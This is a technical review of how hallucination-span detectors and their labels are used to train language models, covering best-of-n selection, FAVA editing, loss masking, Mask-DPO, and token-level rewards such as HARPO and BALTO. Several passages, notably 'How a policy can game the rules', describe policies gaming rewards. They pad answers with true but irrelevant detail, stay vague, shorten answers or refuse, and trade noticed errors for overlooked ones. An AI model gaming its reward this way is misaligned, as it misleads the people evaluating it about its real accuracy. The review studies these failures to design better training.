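Random label errors seem to do limited damage to a detector. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on TRIVIA+ after making about 15% of the training labels wrong, either by flipping labels at random or by substituting the votes of annotators whom the majority had overruled. The detector's F1 on clean test labels fell from 66.3 to between 63.1 and 63.8. Training on labels from a model judge that was wrong about a quarter of the time gave an F1 of 64.3.

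A reward has different needs from a test score. Suppose an answer gets 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many answers, the gap in reward between clean and hallucinated answers is

recall − share of clean answers flagged

Based on the estimates in the table, the gap is about 0.46 for LettuceDetect, 0.53 for RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini, and only 0.24 for RT4CHART with GLM-4.7. GLM-4.7 misses almost no hallucinations, but it penalizes clean answers so often that its verdicts are a poor guide to which answers to reinforce. If the mistakes are random, a small gap mainly slows training, because clean answers still receive more reward over enough samples.

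Missed spans are more harmful because they are systematic. Each unmarked error is labeled as supported text in the training data, so the detector learns to treat similar errors as supported. Yu and colleagues used the new labels to score LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's original labels. Of the characters it marked, 72.7% were hallucinated, but it found only 29.4% of all hallucinated characters. It marked nothing in the "common route" response.

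Suppose a policy trained with GRPO samples four answers, each with one error. The detector catches the two that invent a date but misses the two that state a guess as fact. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the update makes the overstated guesses more likely. The reward would rise while the policy replaced errors that annotators notice with errors they overlook. Testing the policy with the same detector, or on labels with the same omissions, would not reveal the change.

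The effect of a single false mark depends on the reward formula. *HARPO* gives a response a reward of 1 if its detector marks nothing, and otherwise the negative of the marked share of the text. A false mark on 12 characters of a 600-character response lowers the reward from 1 to −0.02, which is about twice the further drop to −0.5 when half the text is marked. With that first mark, the response also loses its separate reward for good writing. Under this formula, whether the detector marks anything matters far more than where its marks begin and end.

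Span boundaries matter more when the penalty falls on individual tokens. One annotator may mark only a wrong number and another the whole phrase around it, so a detector trained on both makes uncertain predictions about the surrounding words. The penalties on those words will vary arbitrarily from one answer to the next, while the penalty on the number will be steadier. Scoring whole sentences, as Wu and colleagues do, avoids most of this problem but makes the penalty less precise. With a typical five-word span, the penalty on a 20-word sentence would cover 15 words that nobody marked.

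## Using span labels without reinforcement learning: selection, editing and fine-tuning

A detector that makes many mistakes can still help if it only has to choose between finished responses. Niu and colleagues used the Llama-2-13B detector they had trained on RAGTruth to choose between two responses to each of the 450 test inputs. In one trial the responses came from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and in the other from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They tried two rules. The lenient rule picks the response with fewer flagged spans and breaks ties at random. The strict rule accepts a response only if the detector flags nothing in it. The table shows how many of the chosen responses contained a hallucination:

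| Rule | Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.4% of 450 | 9.8% of 450 |
| Fewer flagged spans | 41.1% of 450 | 5.6% of 450 |
| No flagged spans | 19.3% of 328 | 4.8% of 448 |

For the weaker models, the strict rule looks more than twice as good as the lenient one because it gives no answer for the 122 inputs where the detector flagged both responses. On all other inputs, both rules pick a response with no flagged spans, and their choices differ only when a tie is broken at random. The lenient rule returned about 185 hallucinated responses in total and the strict rule about 63, so nearly every response that the lenient rule returned for those 122 inputs contained a hallucination.

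Comparing 19.3% with 52.4% therefore exaggerates the detector's effect, because the 328 inputs are easier. Random choice returned about 236 hallucinated responses. At most 122 of these were for the excluded inputs, so at least 114 were for the other 328, a rate of about 35%. The detector probably lowered the rate on the easier inputs from a little over 35% to 19%. That is still a large improvement, but well short of the 63% reduction that Niu and colleagues report.

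Something was almost always wrong in the excluded inputs, where the detector flagged both drafts, so a system could respond to two flags by declining to answer or writing more drafts.

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) tested larger numbers of drafts. Its dataset, M-HalDetect, has 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 photographs, all written by the image-reading model InstructBLIP. Ten annotators marked parts of each description as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", which covers subjective remarks such as a comment on the vibrancy of urban life. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose the best of several descriptions. People then checked the results for 50 new images and measured the share of words that were truthful, excluding analysis.

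InstructBLIP's ordinary descriptions were 71% truthful. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 drafts raised this to 82%, and picking the best of 64 raised it to 87%, so four times as many drafts added only five points. The reward model also helped with models whose errors it had not seen in training. With 16 drafts, it raised mPLUG-Owl from 48% to 71% and LLaVA, which was already more accurate, from 81% to 83%.

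### Correcting the marked text

When every draft has an error, an editor can still correct one. Mishra and colleagues tested FAVA as an editor on biographies by ChatGPT and two sizes of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of Llama. They scored the biographies with FActScore, which splits a text into atomic facts (short statements that each make one claim) and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports:

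| Editor | ChatGPT's biographies | Alpaca 13B's | Alpaca 7B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT | 58.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama-2-chat | 52.6 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama-2-chat with retrieval | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

FAVA was the only editor that improved all three sets, by 3.3, 9.3 and 4.4 points. ChatGPT without retrieved documents made all three worse. Mishra and colleagues found that ChatGPT often confused the error types and marked too many statements as contradictory or subjective. A false alarm does more harm in editing than in selection, because the editor may delete a correct fact or replace it with a wrong one. The best biographies contained the most correct facts that editing could damage, and ChatGPT's edits lowered their score by 8.1 points.

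Much of FAVA's improvement depended on the documents it was given. In a separate test on Alpaca 13B's biographies, FAVA raised FActScore by 1.7 points with one retrieved document and 4.5 with five. Including the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article increased the gain to 7.6. FActScore checks biographies against the same article, so the editor had access to some of the text used for scoring. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with a reference like this.

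Deleting unsupported facts also raises FActScore. If a biography has 20 facts and Wikipedia supports 10, deleting five of the unsupported ones raises the score from 50% to 67% without adding anything true. FAVA deletes invented, subjective and unverifiable statements by design, so the score doesn't show how much of FAVA's gain came from corrections. Somewhat reassuringly, people who examined 50 outputs judged FAVA's edits to be right more often than those of ChatGPT with retrieval.

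### Leaving errors out of the training text

A detector can also clean up a model's training examples. Goyal and Durrett tried this early on with the BBC dataset, because many of the journalists' summaries contain unsupported facts.

They took the detector they had trained on human-annotated summaries and ran it over a summarizer's training data. Ordinary training maximizes the log-probability of every word in the example summary. They maximized

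sum over words of Mᵢ × log p(wordᵢ | article, earlier words)

where Mᵢ is 0 if the detector flags word i and 1 otherwise. The summarizer still reads a flagged word as context for the next one, but it no longer learns to produce it.

They trained the summarizer BART on 50,000 examples with and without this mask. With the mask, the share of words in new summaries that the detector flagged as unsupported fell from 32.2% to 23.7%. Seven people also judged the summaries of 50 articles, and the average share of "factual" verdicts rose from 37.4% to 46.5%. A general-purpose method for noisy training data reached only 39.1%. More than half of the verdicts on the improved summaries were still negative.

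Masking tolerates false alarms well. The detector found 84% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported. Masking a supported word wastes a little training data, whereas penalizing it would teach the summarizer to avoid the word. But masking can only stop a model from learning the errors in its training examples, and doesn't directly correct errors the model already makes.

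### Turning flagged spans into preference pairs

DPO can lower the probability of those errors because each training pair includes an answer to avoid. A developer can pair sampled answers that the detector ranks differently, or have a model rewrite the flagged parts of an answer and pair the corrected version, as the preferred answer, with the original.

RAG-HAT, a 2024 method from the RAGTruth team, follows the second route. It detects hallucinations in RAG answers, rewrites the answers and trains on the pairs of original and rewritten answers with DPO. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) do the same for vision-language models in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*. They also rate the severity of each hallucination so that training concentrates on the worst ones.

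The choice of route affects which sentences DPO penalizes. Take a question about Marie Curie and two sampled answers, each with two sentences. The preferred answer is entirely true, while the dispreferred one has a true sentence followed by a false one. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the answers' log-ratios, and each answer's log-ratio is the sum of those of its sentences. In the first update the policy is identical to the starting model, so the gap is zero. If β, the setting that controls how closely the policy must stay to the starting model, is 0.1, the update pushes on the log-probability of each sentence with a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05:

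| Answer | Sentence | True? | Ordinary DPO | With a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Yes | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Preferred | She won two Nobel Prizes. | Yes | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Dispreferred | Marie Curie co-discovered polonium. | Yes | −0.05 | 0 |
| Dispreferred | She won three Nobel Prizes. | No | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the true sentence about polonium as strongly as that of the false one. The mask removes the penalty on the true sentence. It would also stop DPO from reinforcing a false sentence in the preferred answer.

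A rewritten pair gives much of this benefit without a mask. Suppose the dispreferred answer is "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won three Nobel Prizes", and the rewriter changes only "three" to "two". The text before that word is the same in both answers and has the same context, so its +0.05 and −0.05 cancel. Training then concentrates on the number, which targets the error more precisely than masking whole sentences does.

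Rewriting can also produce span labels as a by-product. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an edit-distance algorithm to find the tokens that changed between the original answer and the rewritten one. It also notes that a model usually gives a low probability to the first token of an incorrect span but much higher probabilities to the rest, because they fit what came before. A penalty spread evenly over a span therefore falls partly on tokens that merely follow from the first mistake.

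### What masking adds to DPO

The mask in the Marie Curie example comes from *Mask-DPO* by Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions that require factual knowledge. For each question, they sampled several answers from the model and used a detector, ANAH-v2, to check every sentence. They then paired the answer with the highest share of correct sentences (preferred) with the one with the lowest (dispreferred). During training, the mask dropped false sentences from the preferred answer and true sentences from the dispreferred one.

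The test used 177 questions on topics absent from the training data. Because ANAH-v2 had chosen the training pairs, Gu and colleagues also scored the answers with FActScore:

| Training | Correct sentences, by ANAH-v2 | Supported facts, by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The Mask-DPO and ordinary DPO runs used the same detector, so comparing them is a fairly good test of whether finer labels help. Mask-DPO scored higher on both measures, by 13% on ANAH-v2 and 9% on FActScore. But its total improvement over the untrained model is 58% on ANAH-v2, which was also used to choose the training pairs, and only 32% on FActScore, so some of the gain probably reflects biases in ANAH-v2.

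Some of the improvement also comes from stating fewer facts. On a separate test of biographies, Mask-DPO raised FActScore from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of supported facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2. Unsupported facts fell faster, from 31.6 to 15.2. FactTune, an earlier DPO method without a mask, scored almost as well (38.0%) and kept 15.9 supported facts, so a user who wanted a full biography might prefer FactTune's.

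The source of the pairs mattered more than the mask. When Gu and colleagues sampled the answers from another model, InternLM2-7B, the ANAH-v2 score was only 59.4%. In another experiment, they gave Llama a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the dispreferred ones. This should have made the preferred answers more accurate, but the trained model scored 39.4%, worse than with no training. It also wrote 2,224 sentences on the test questions, up from 937 before training. Gu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference in prompts. The preferred answers may have included details that Llama could only have got from the document, and training on them may have taught it to offer similar details without knowing them.

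If the rewriter used to build preference pairs adds facts that the policy can't get from its training or its prompt, DPO may teach the policy to guess. The risk is smaller in RAG, where the prompt includes the source and the policy can learn to use it.

More varied questions also helped. With the same number of training questions, covering 2,682 topics once each gave a score of 69.0%, while covering 894 topics three times each gave 65.0%.

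Selection alone scored about as well as training. The best of 16 answers from the untrained model, as chosen by ANAH-v2, scored 73.4%, compared with 70.7% for a single answer from the Mask-DPO model under the same sampling settings. Combining the two methods clearly helped, since the best of 16 from the trained model scored 89.8%. ANAH-v2 both chose and graded the answers in both selection tests, which biases the results in favor of selection.

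### Training on marked segments without pairs

Preference pairs are not essential. Gunjal and colleagues modified DPO to learn directly from the marked segments of a single description. For each segment, r is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the starting model's. The loss is

accurate segment: −log σ(βr)

inaccurate segment: −log σ(−βr)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Lowering the loss makes accurate segments more likely and inaccurate ones less likely, and the rest of the text has no effect. This suits span-annotated datasets, which usually have marks on individual answers and no record of which answer people preferred.

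InstructBLIP's descriptions went from 71% to 83% truthful when the model always chose its most likely next word. Choosing the best of 16 drafts gave about the same result but required generating the extra drafts. The evaluation covered only 50 images, so the two methods could easily rank differently on another sample.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried penalizing the analysis segments along with the inaccurate ones. The resulting descriptions were only 70% truthful, slightly worse than before training. InstructBLIP tends to end a description with a sentence of analysis, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that discouraging this sentence led the model to keep writing after it had run out of accurate things to say. A penalty on one kind of text can therefore cause errors elsewhere, which a developer would miss by checking only whether the penalized text became rarer.

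The training had a milder side effect even when it ignored spans labelled as analysis. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that the descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise, and a vague description is less likely to contain an error.

Newer work doesn't settle how detailed the labels need to be. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses only a yes-or-no factuality label for each response. It swaps the preferred and rejected responses when the preferred one is less factual, and requires a wider margin between them when their factuality differs. This reduced hallucination rates in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, although the model with the largest reduction, Qwen3-8B, became a little less helpful. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) adds a span-level term to DPO for image-reading models, but its spans mark the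 words that carry the answer, not the errors. Neither paper compares its method with training on hallucination spans, so Gu and colleagues' experiment remains the more direct evidence that locating errors helps.

The side effects may also extend to abilities that hallucination tests don't measure. *DA-DPO* (2026) found that ordinary DPO reduced hallucinations in image-reading models but also lowered their scores on tests of general ability. Giving more weight to the harder preference pairs made the drop smaller on most of those tests.

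### Teaching the model to detect while it writes

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, use span labels without turning them into preferences at all. They attach a detection head, a small neural network, to a middle layer of the generating model. The head reads the model's internal representation of each token and estimates the probability that the token is hallucinated. Training minimizes

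next-token loss + λ × detection loss

with λ set to 1. The detection loss also adjusts the layers below the head, so the model learns representations in which hallucinated and supported tokens are easier to tell apart. Nothing in the formula directly makes a hallucinated token less likely. Ridder and colleagues' idea is that a model whose internal states distinguish the two more clearly will also write fewer hallucinations.

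The questions are about facts with Wikipedia references dated after May 23, 2024, too recent for the four models that answered them, so that the answers could come only from the supplied passages. Half of the prompts include the passage with the answer. The other half include only similar passages, so the model should decline to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the hallucinated tokens in the resulting 18,492 responses. One person checked 100 of its response-level verdicts and found an F1 of 95.4%, but did not check the positions of the marks.

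The table compares models before and after training. The "text only" version of Llama-2-7B learned from reference answers without a detection head. The refusal rates are calculated from Ridder and colleagues' figures for overall refusals and for accuracy in deciding whether to answer:

| Model | Responses with a hallucination | If the passages have the answer | If they do not | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused |
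|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 57.0% | 43.0% | 70.9% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama-2-7B, text only | 43.8% | 60.9% | 26.8% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama-2-7B, detection head | 13.3% | 15.5% | 11.1% | 4% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, detection head | 3.6% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 1% | 92% |

With the detection head, Llama-2-7B refused far more of the unanswerable questions and fewer of the answerable ones, so it did not improve simply by refusing more often. The text-only version refused more of both. Its refusal and hallucination rates on answerable questions add up to more than 100%, so some refusals must count as hallucinations, presumably because they wrongly claim that the passages lack the answer.

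The comparison with text-only training probably mixes the effect of the detection head with the effect of different training text. The detection loss needs responses with marked errors, so the version with the head seems to have learned from the four models' labelled responses, while the text-only version learned from reference answers. Training on the same labelled responses with λ set to 0 would isolate the effect of the head.

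The large reduction was also mostly in Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023. Qwen3-4B, released two years later, hallucinated in 5.6% of its responses before this training, less than half as often as Llama-2-7B did after it. The detection head lowered Qwen3-4B's rate by two percentage points, about a third of its errors, but Ridder and colleagues did not run a text-only version of Qwen3-4B for comparison. They also did not test whether either model became worse at other tasks.

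## How marked spans are turned into reward for individual tokens

Reinforcement learning gives every token in an answer a weight, including tokens that no detector marked. The same marked span can lead to very different weights, depending on the conversion rule.

Suppose a policy writes 100 tokens about a company's annual report, in five sentences of 20 tokens each. It gets a percentage wrong in the middle of the fourth sentence, and the detector marks the three tokens of that percentage. Another 30 tokens belong to factual claims that the report supports. The remaining 67 are neutral because they either make no checkable claim or are the correct words around the wrong percentage. Assume for now that all these labels are right.

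### One score for the whole answer

With a yes-or-no reward, the answer scores 0, and GRPO compares that score with those of the other answers in its group. If four of the group's eight answers have no marked errors, every token in this answer gets an advantage of −1. The tokens that state the wrong percentage receive 3% of the total penalty, while those in the supported claims receive 30%.

In general, if a share p of the group is clean, the advantage of each hallucinated answer is

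−√(p / (1 − p))

so the penalty is weakest where errors are most common. It is −0.77 when five of eight answers contain a hallucination, −0.38 when seven do, and zero when all eight do. The pilot study by Li and colleagues, in which 94.7% of the groups contained a hallucinated response, suggests that this matters in practice. Groups with five or more such responses supplied 76.6% of all the hallucinations, so most errors occurred where a yes-or-no reward penalizes them only weakly.

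*HARPO* uses the marked spans but still gives each answer a single score. The score is 1 if the detector marks nothing, and otherwise it is the negative of the fraction of the answer that is marked. The example scores −0.03, and the first marked token causes nearly all of the drop from 1. In a group of four clean answers and four like the example, GRPO's standardization turns the −0.03 into −1 on every token, the same value as with the yes-or-no reward.

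The marked share matters much more when no answer in the group is clean. Here are two groups of four answers:

| Marked share of each answer | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 1, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04 | +1.73, −0.55, −0.58, −0.60 |
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | −0.01, −0.02, −0.03, −0.04 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

In the group without a clean answer, standardization magnifies differences of one percentage point. The policy can therefore learn from groups that would give no signal under a yes-or-no reward, but a stray marked word can also determine which answers the update reinforces.

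HARPO adds a score for writing quality, but only if the detector marks nothing. Suppose the writing score runs from 0 to 1. If training averaged the two scores, a beautifully written answer with the wrong percentage would get (1 − 0.03)/2 = 0.485, almost as much as a badly written answer with no marked spans (0.5). Withholding the writing score prevents the policy from offsetting errors with good writing.

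### A reward for each sentence

Wu and colleagues place rewards inside the answer. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), gives token t the reward

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t ends segment j) · wₖ · Rₖ(j) − β · log(P(t) / P₀(t))

The sums run over the reward models k and the segments j that each model scores. The term 1(t ends segment j) is 1 for the last token of a segment and 0 for the others, so each segment's reward arrives at its end. There are three reward models:

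- relevance, which scores each part of a sentence +1 or −1, with a weight w of 0.3
- factuality, which scores each sentence +1 or −1, with a weight of 0.5
- completeness, which scores the whole answer, with a weight of 0.3

The last part of the formula is the penalty for moving away from the starting model. P(t) is the policy's probability for the token and P₀(t) is the starting model's. Wu and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 for question answering, so the penalty for a token that has become twice as likely is 0.3 × log 2 ≈ 0.21.

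In the example, the factuality model gives −0.5 at the end of the fourth sentence and +0.5 at the end of each of the other four. The training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then spreads these rewards over the other tokens using a value model, a second network that predicts after each token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage adds up the value model's prediction errors from that point on, which are the differences between what it predicted and what happened. In Wu and colleagues' settings, an error loses 5% of its weight for each token of distance, if no other discount applies.

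Suppose the value model predicts until the last token that the fourth sentence will be correct. The predicted reward is +0.5 and the actual reward is −0.5, a difference of −1. The last token of the sentence gets the full −1, each token of the wrong percentage gets about −0.63 to −0.70, and the first token of the sentence gets −0.38. Some of the penalty also reaches the three earlier, correct sentences. The wrong percentage gets about a tenth of the total penalty, which is better than 3% but still not very precise.

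If the value model learns to recognize a wrong percentage as soon as the policy writes it, its prediction drops there, which centers the penalty on the error. The precision of a sentence-level reward therefore depends partly on the value model, which is never given the span labels.

### Balancing penalties and bonuses

Li and colleagues' method, BALTO, skips both the group comparison and the value model and sets the advantages directly. A language model lists the factual claims in an answer, checks each one against the source, and picks out the smallest piece that makes a claim false. In their example, "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", it marks only "11.4%". If an answer has N⁻ hallucinated tokens and N⁺ supported ones, the advantages are

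hallucinated token: −1

supported token: N⁻ / N⁺

neutral token: 0

In the 100-token example, each supported token gets 3/30 = +0.1, so the bonuses add up to +3 and cancel the penalties of −3. The rule still works when all eight answers in a group contain errors. If an answer has no errors, all its tokens get zero, because Li and colleagues did not want to teach the policy to add safe but unnecessary claims.

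This is what the tokens in the example receive under each rule, using the same groups and value model as above:

| Rule | 3 hallucinated tokens | 30 supported tokens | 67 neutral tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no score | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| HARPO | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF, factuality only | −0.63 to −0.70 | −1 to 0, by position | −1 to 0, by position |
| BALTO | −1 | +0.1 | 0 |

Even a perfectly placed penalty only makes "11.4%" less likely and every alternative more likely, including other wrong numbers. It doesn't indicate the right percentage. In RAG, the correct number is in the prompt and is probably the most likely alternative, but a policy answering from memory doesn't have the number in its prompt.

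*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of an answer's sentences to the reward for a correct final answer, and also adjusts the advantages within each answer. In the version that Li and colleagues implemented, the advantage changes sign for supported claims if the answer's advantage is negative, and for hallucinated claims if it is positive. With an advantage of −1, the supported tokens in the example would get +1 and the neutral ones would keep −1. But the size of each token's advantage still depends on how the answer scores relative to its group, so if all the answers score the same, even the tokens in the wrong percentage get zero.

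### How a policy can game the rules

If BALTO had penalties but no bonuses, it would favor short answers, as a simple count of marked spans does. A model could avoid the whole penalty without losing any reward by leaving out the fourth sentence, even if the reader needed the information in it.

Fixed bonuses have the opposite problem of rewarding padding. If each supported token received +1 and each hallucinated token −1, the example would total +27, and ten more tokens of true but useless detail would raise it to +37. Under BALTO's rule, the same padding leaves the total at zero and lowers the bonus per supported token from 0.1 to 0.075.

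A penalty based on the share of false claims can also encourage padding. If one claim in ten is false, the penalty is 0.1, but repeating the nine true claims lowers it to 1/19, or about 0.05. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, calls such a penalty naive. The model's developers instead weight claims by their meaning, so that repetition has less effect, and make the penalty's strength depend on how well the answer performs its medical task.

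Padding can raise the sentence-level reward too. A true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.5 for factuality and loses 0.3 for relevance if it has a single part, a net gain of 0.2 before the drift penalty. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became about 76% longer and the policy copied much of the text from the passages.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, tried to prevent both very short answers and padding. They reward each correct statement and penalize each false one, assigning the reward or penalty to the statement's last token. A separate reward for informativeness discourages refusals and very brief answers. It grows with the logarithm of the information in a sentence, so packing more into one sentence soon adds little reward. Adding new sentences can still increase the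 reward, but their policy doesn't seem to have exploited this much. Llama-3.1-8B's biographies averaged 17.3 correct facts after training, compared with 17.6 before.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw padding in their own training runs. When they asked one model who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward combines three terms:

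F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total. They tested the terms separately on Llama-3.1-8B, with these averages over six benchmarks:

| Terms in the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
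| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for detail improved both factuality measures but made the answers worse, because the policy added general facts that had little to do with the question. The resulting model was the worst of the three trained models, but a developer who looked only at the first two columns would have chosen it.

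Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone did not make these answers shorter, perhaps because of the "+ 1" in the formula. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.5, while one with 50 claims, all correct, scores 0.98, so the precision term already favors longer answers.

A single score for the whole answer works better in practice than the 100-token example suggests. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Almost all of the reduction was therefore in incorrect claims, even though each penalty applied to the whole answer.

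The drift penalty was essential to this result. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made it too weak, the policy learned to give short, uninformative answers. With a reward based on the share of supported claims, the policy shifted towards trivially true or irrelevant statements, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the yes-or-no reward, the score fell only to 53.9.

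The two rewards also check for different things, one for contradictions and the other for support. Turning the share of supported claims into a yes-or-no score still made the policy less helpful, so the yes-or-no format can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't test token-level rewards, so their results show that a single score can work well, but not whether marking the errors would work better.

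BALTO's rule is harder to game by refusing, because a refusal gets no reward. But a policy can still avoid penalties by being vague, for example by writing that revenue "declined" without saying by how much. Li and colleagues' trained models often made fewer claims than the originals.

### What the variance theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues also argue that BALTO makes training steadier. Each token has a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that token more likely. An update adds up these gradients, each multiplied by its token's weight. If σ² is the variance of one token's gradient, wᵢ is the weight of token i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the gradients of tokens i and j, the variance of the sum is

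σ² × (Σ wᵢ² + Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different tokens. The theorem compares answers of the same length, T, under BALTO and a standardized yes-or-no reward. It makes two assumptions about the gradients:

- All tokens' gradients are equally noisy and have the same pattern of noise, although some pairs may be more correlated than others.
- The average correlation between pairs is not negative.

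With a single score, every token has the same weight, A. The variance is then at least A²Tσ² under the second assumption. Standardization makes A² equal 1 on average, so the average variance is at least Tσ².

For BALTO, the variance is greatest if the correlations make every term in the second sum as large as possible. It then equals σ² times the square of the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs. The penalties contribute N⁻ to that sum and the bonuses contribute N⁺ × N⁻/N⁺, which is also N⁻. The variance is therefore at most (2N⁻)²σ², and BALTO is guaranteed to have the lower variance if

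4 × average of (N⁻)² < T

The 100-token example meets this condition, since 4 × 3² = 36. Longer answers may not, because the left side grows with the square of the length if the share of hallucinated tokens stays the same. At a constant 2.77%, the average in the pilot study, the condition fails beyond about 326 tokens. At 5.6%, the share of words that Itkin found marked in RAGTruth, the limit would be about 80 tokens, which is shorter than the average RAGTruth response. If the share varies between answers but has the same average, the limit is lower, because squaring gives extra weight to answers with high shares.

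When the condition fails, BALTO is no longer guaranteed to have the lower variance, but it may still have it. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, of which 28 are hallucinated and 300 are supported. Under the theorem, BALTO's variance could be as high as 3,136σ², well above the single score's minimum of 1,000σ². BALTO would reach that maximum only if the hallucinated tokens' gradients matched perfectly and pointed in exactly the opposite direction from the supported tokens' gradients. If the gradients were uncorrelated, the variances would be about 31σ² for BALTO and 1,000σ² for a single score with A² = 1.

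The theorem also covers only the raw sum of gradients, before the training algorithm limits large changes and divides by length. BALTO divides by the number of factual tokens (33 in the example), while GRPO divides by all 100. After that division, BALTO's upper limit is 36/33² = 0.033σ² and the single score's lower limit is 100/100² = 0.010σ², so BALTO is no longer guaranteed to have lower variance, even for the short answer. With uncorrelated gradients, its variance would still be lower, at 0.003σ². Li and colleagues acknowledge that these steps need separate treatment, and that the theorem covers only the variation among answers with the same reward and token labels.

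Low variance isn't an advantage by itself, either. Dividing every weight by ten would reduce the variance a hundredfold, but it would also make each update ten times smaller. Lower variance helps only if the noise shrinks relative to the useful part of the update, and the theorem doesn't measure that ratio.

A second theorem describes how the average size of the update depends on p, the share of clean answers. With a single score, the average update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so it approaches zero when almost every answer contains an error. BALTO's average update is proportional to 1 − p, so it is largest in that case. This fits the conditions in the pilot study, where hallucinated answers were often in the majority.

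Li and colleagues also warn that a single score's penalty for a rare error grows without limit as p approaches 1. But in a group of eight, the penalty can't exceed √7, or about 2.65. They add that BALTO's weights always stay between −1 and 1, though this is true only if an answer has at least as many supported tokens as hallucinated ones. With 20 hallucinated tokens and five supported ones, each supported token would get a weight of +4.

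### When the labels are wrong

Both theorems take the labels as given, so they can't show whether the updates move the policy in the right direction. If the detector misses the wrong percentage in the example, a yes-or-no reward can reinforce that error along with the rest of the answer, whereas BALTO gives every token zero. If the detector catches the percentage but labels a wrong date elsewhere as supported, BALTO gives the date +0.1. That reward is small, but training would repeat it whenever the detector made the same mistake.

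False marks do more harm under BALTO than missed errors. If the detector wrongly marks three supported tokens in a clean answer, each gets −1, and the other 27 get +0.11. A yes-or-no reward would penalize all 100 tokens. BALTO penalizes fewer, but those words state facts that the answer should contain.

People checked Li and colleagues' evaluator on 90 samples and found that it caught 92.4% of the hallucinated claims, but only 81.3% of the claims it judged hallucinated really were. So the source supported nearly one in five of the claims that BALTO penalized. When Li and colleagues added label errors on purpose, wrongly penalizing 20% of the supported tokens did far more damage than missing 20% of the hallucinated ones. The comparison is uneven, though, because in an answer like the example, the first change affects six tokens and the second affects fewer than one.

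## Reinforcement learning with reward models trained on human span labels

Two experiments used reward models trained on human-marked spans to test whether a policy ends up making fewer errors, which the arithmetic of token weights can't show. In 2023, Wu and colleagues trained a small question-answering model and had people check the results. *HARPO*, by a team at Huawei, followed in October 2026 with newer models, but it used the same reward model to train them and to count their hallucinations.

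### Marking three kinds of error

Wu and colleagues built their dataset, QA-Feedback, from the ambiguous questions in ASQA. Each prompt includes passages with the information needed for a full answer. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

The policy was T5-large, a 2019 model with about 770 million parameters. It first learned from 1,000 human-written answers. It then answered the remaining training and development questions, and workers marked the errors in one answer to each. They used three categories:

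- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that are wrong or that the passages do not support
- missing information, which applies to the answer as a whole

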